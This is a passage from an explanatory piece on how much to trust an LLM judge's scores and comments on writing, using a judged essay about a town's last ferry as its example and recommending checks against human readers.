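Suppose a writer asks an LLM judge to assess an 800-word essay about the last ferry in a small town. The judge gives the style a 7 out of 10 and comments that five of the six sentences in the third paragraph begin with "The ferry", and that the most memorable detail, a spare coat the captain kept for schoolchildren, is in the middle of the longest sentence. It suggests opening the paragraph with the coat.

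A score of 7 from an LLM judge is hard for an essay's writer to use. The essay is typical if the judge gives most competent essays a 7, but unusually good if the judge rarely goes above 6. The writer doesn't know which is true, and wouldn't learn what to change from knowing.

The writer can check the comment in about a minute by counting the sentences, and five of the six do begin with "The ferry". If only two had, the writer could have dismissed the comment. Whether the coat is the most memorable detail is a matter of taste, but the writer can form an opinion or ask a friend which detail stood out.

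Advice can be wrong even when the facts behind it are confirmed. The repetition may be meant to suggest a boat that makes the same crossing every day, and the writer might keep it and move only the coat. A judge without information about the writer's intention can identify the pattern, but the writer has to decide whether it is a fault.

The writer makes the change, and the judge again gives a 7. The revision may still have helped, because a whole-number score can stay the same while the judge's probabilities shift toward a higher score.

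Even a rise to 8 would be weak evidence that the text had improved, because the revision followed the judge's advice. The judge may give higher scores to texts that match its preferences. A more informative test would be to show both versions to a few people from the intended audience, without saying which is newer, and ask which they would rather keep reading.

### When to rely on each output

A score is trustworthy when the same judge, with the same prompt, has already come close to human scores on similar texts. The comparison should cover how the texts rank and the average and spread of their scores. Scores are safest to use when they are averaged over many texts or when the judge can compare an answer with a correct one. They are least safe for deciding whether one person passes or which of two well-written stories has the better style.

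Without human scores for comparison, a judge's numbers can at most help someone decide what to read first, and only if they vary enough. The 6s and 7s that GPT-4o gave to ICLR papers vary too little even for that.

A comment is trustworthy when it makes a claim about a particular passage and a reader who knows enough to check the claim has confirmed it. Most writers can check a comment about repeated sentence openings, but a comment about the law or physics in a text may need an expert. Students who are struggling with a subject are the least able to recognize a mistaken comment, so a teacher should check the comments first, as the assistants did in the economics course.

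General praise and recommendations are overall judgments, so they need the same evidence as a score. So does one LLM's claim that another LLM's comments are helpful. Comments meant to improve drafts should be tested by whether readers prefer the revised versions without knowing which ones were revised.
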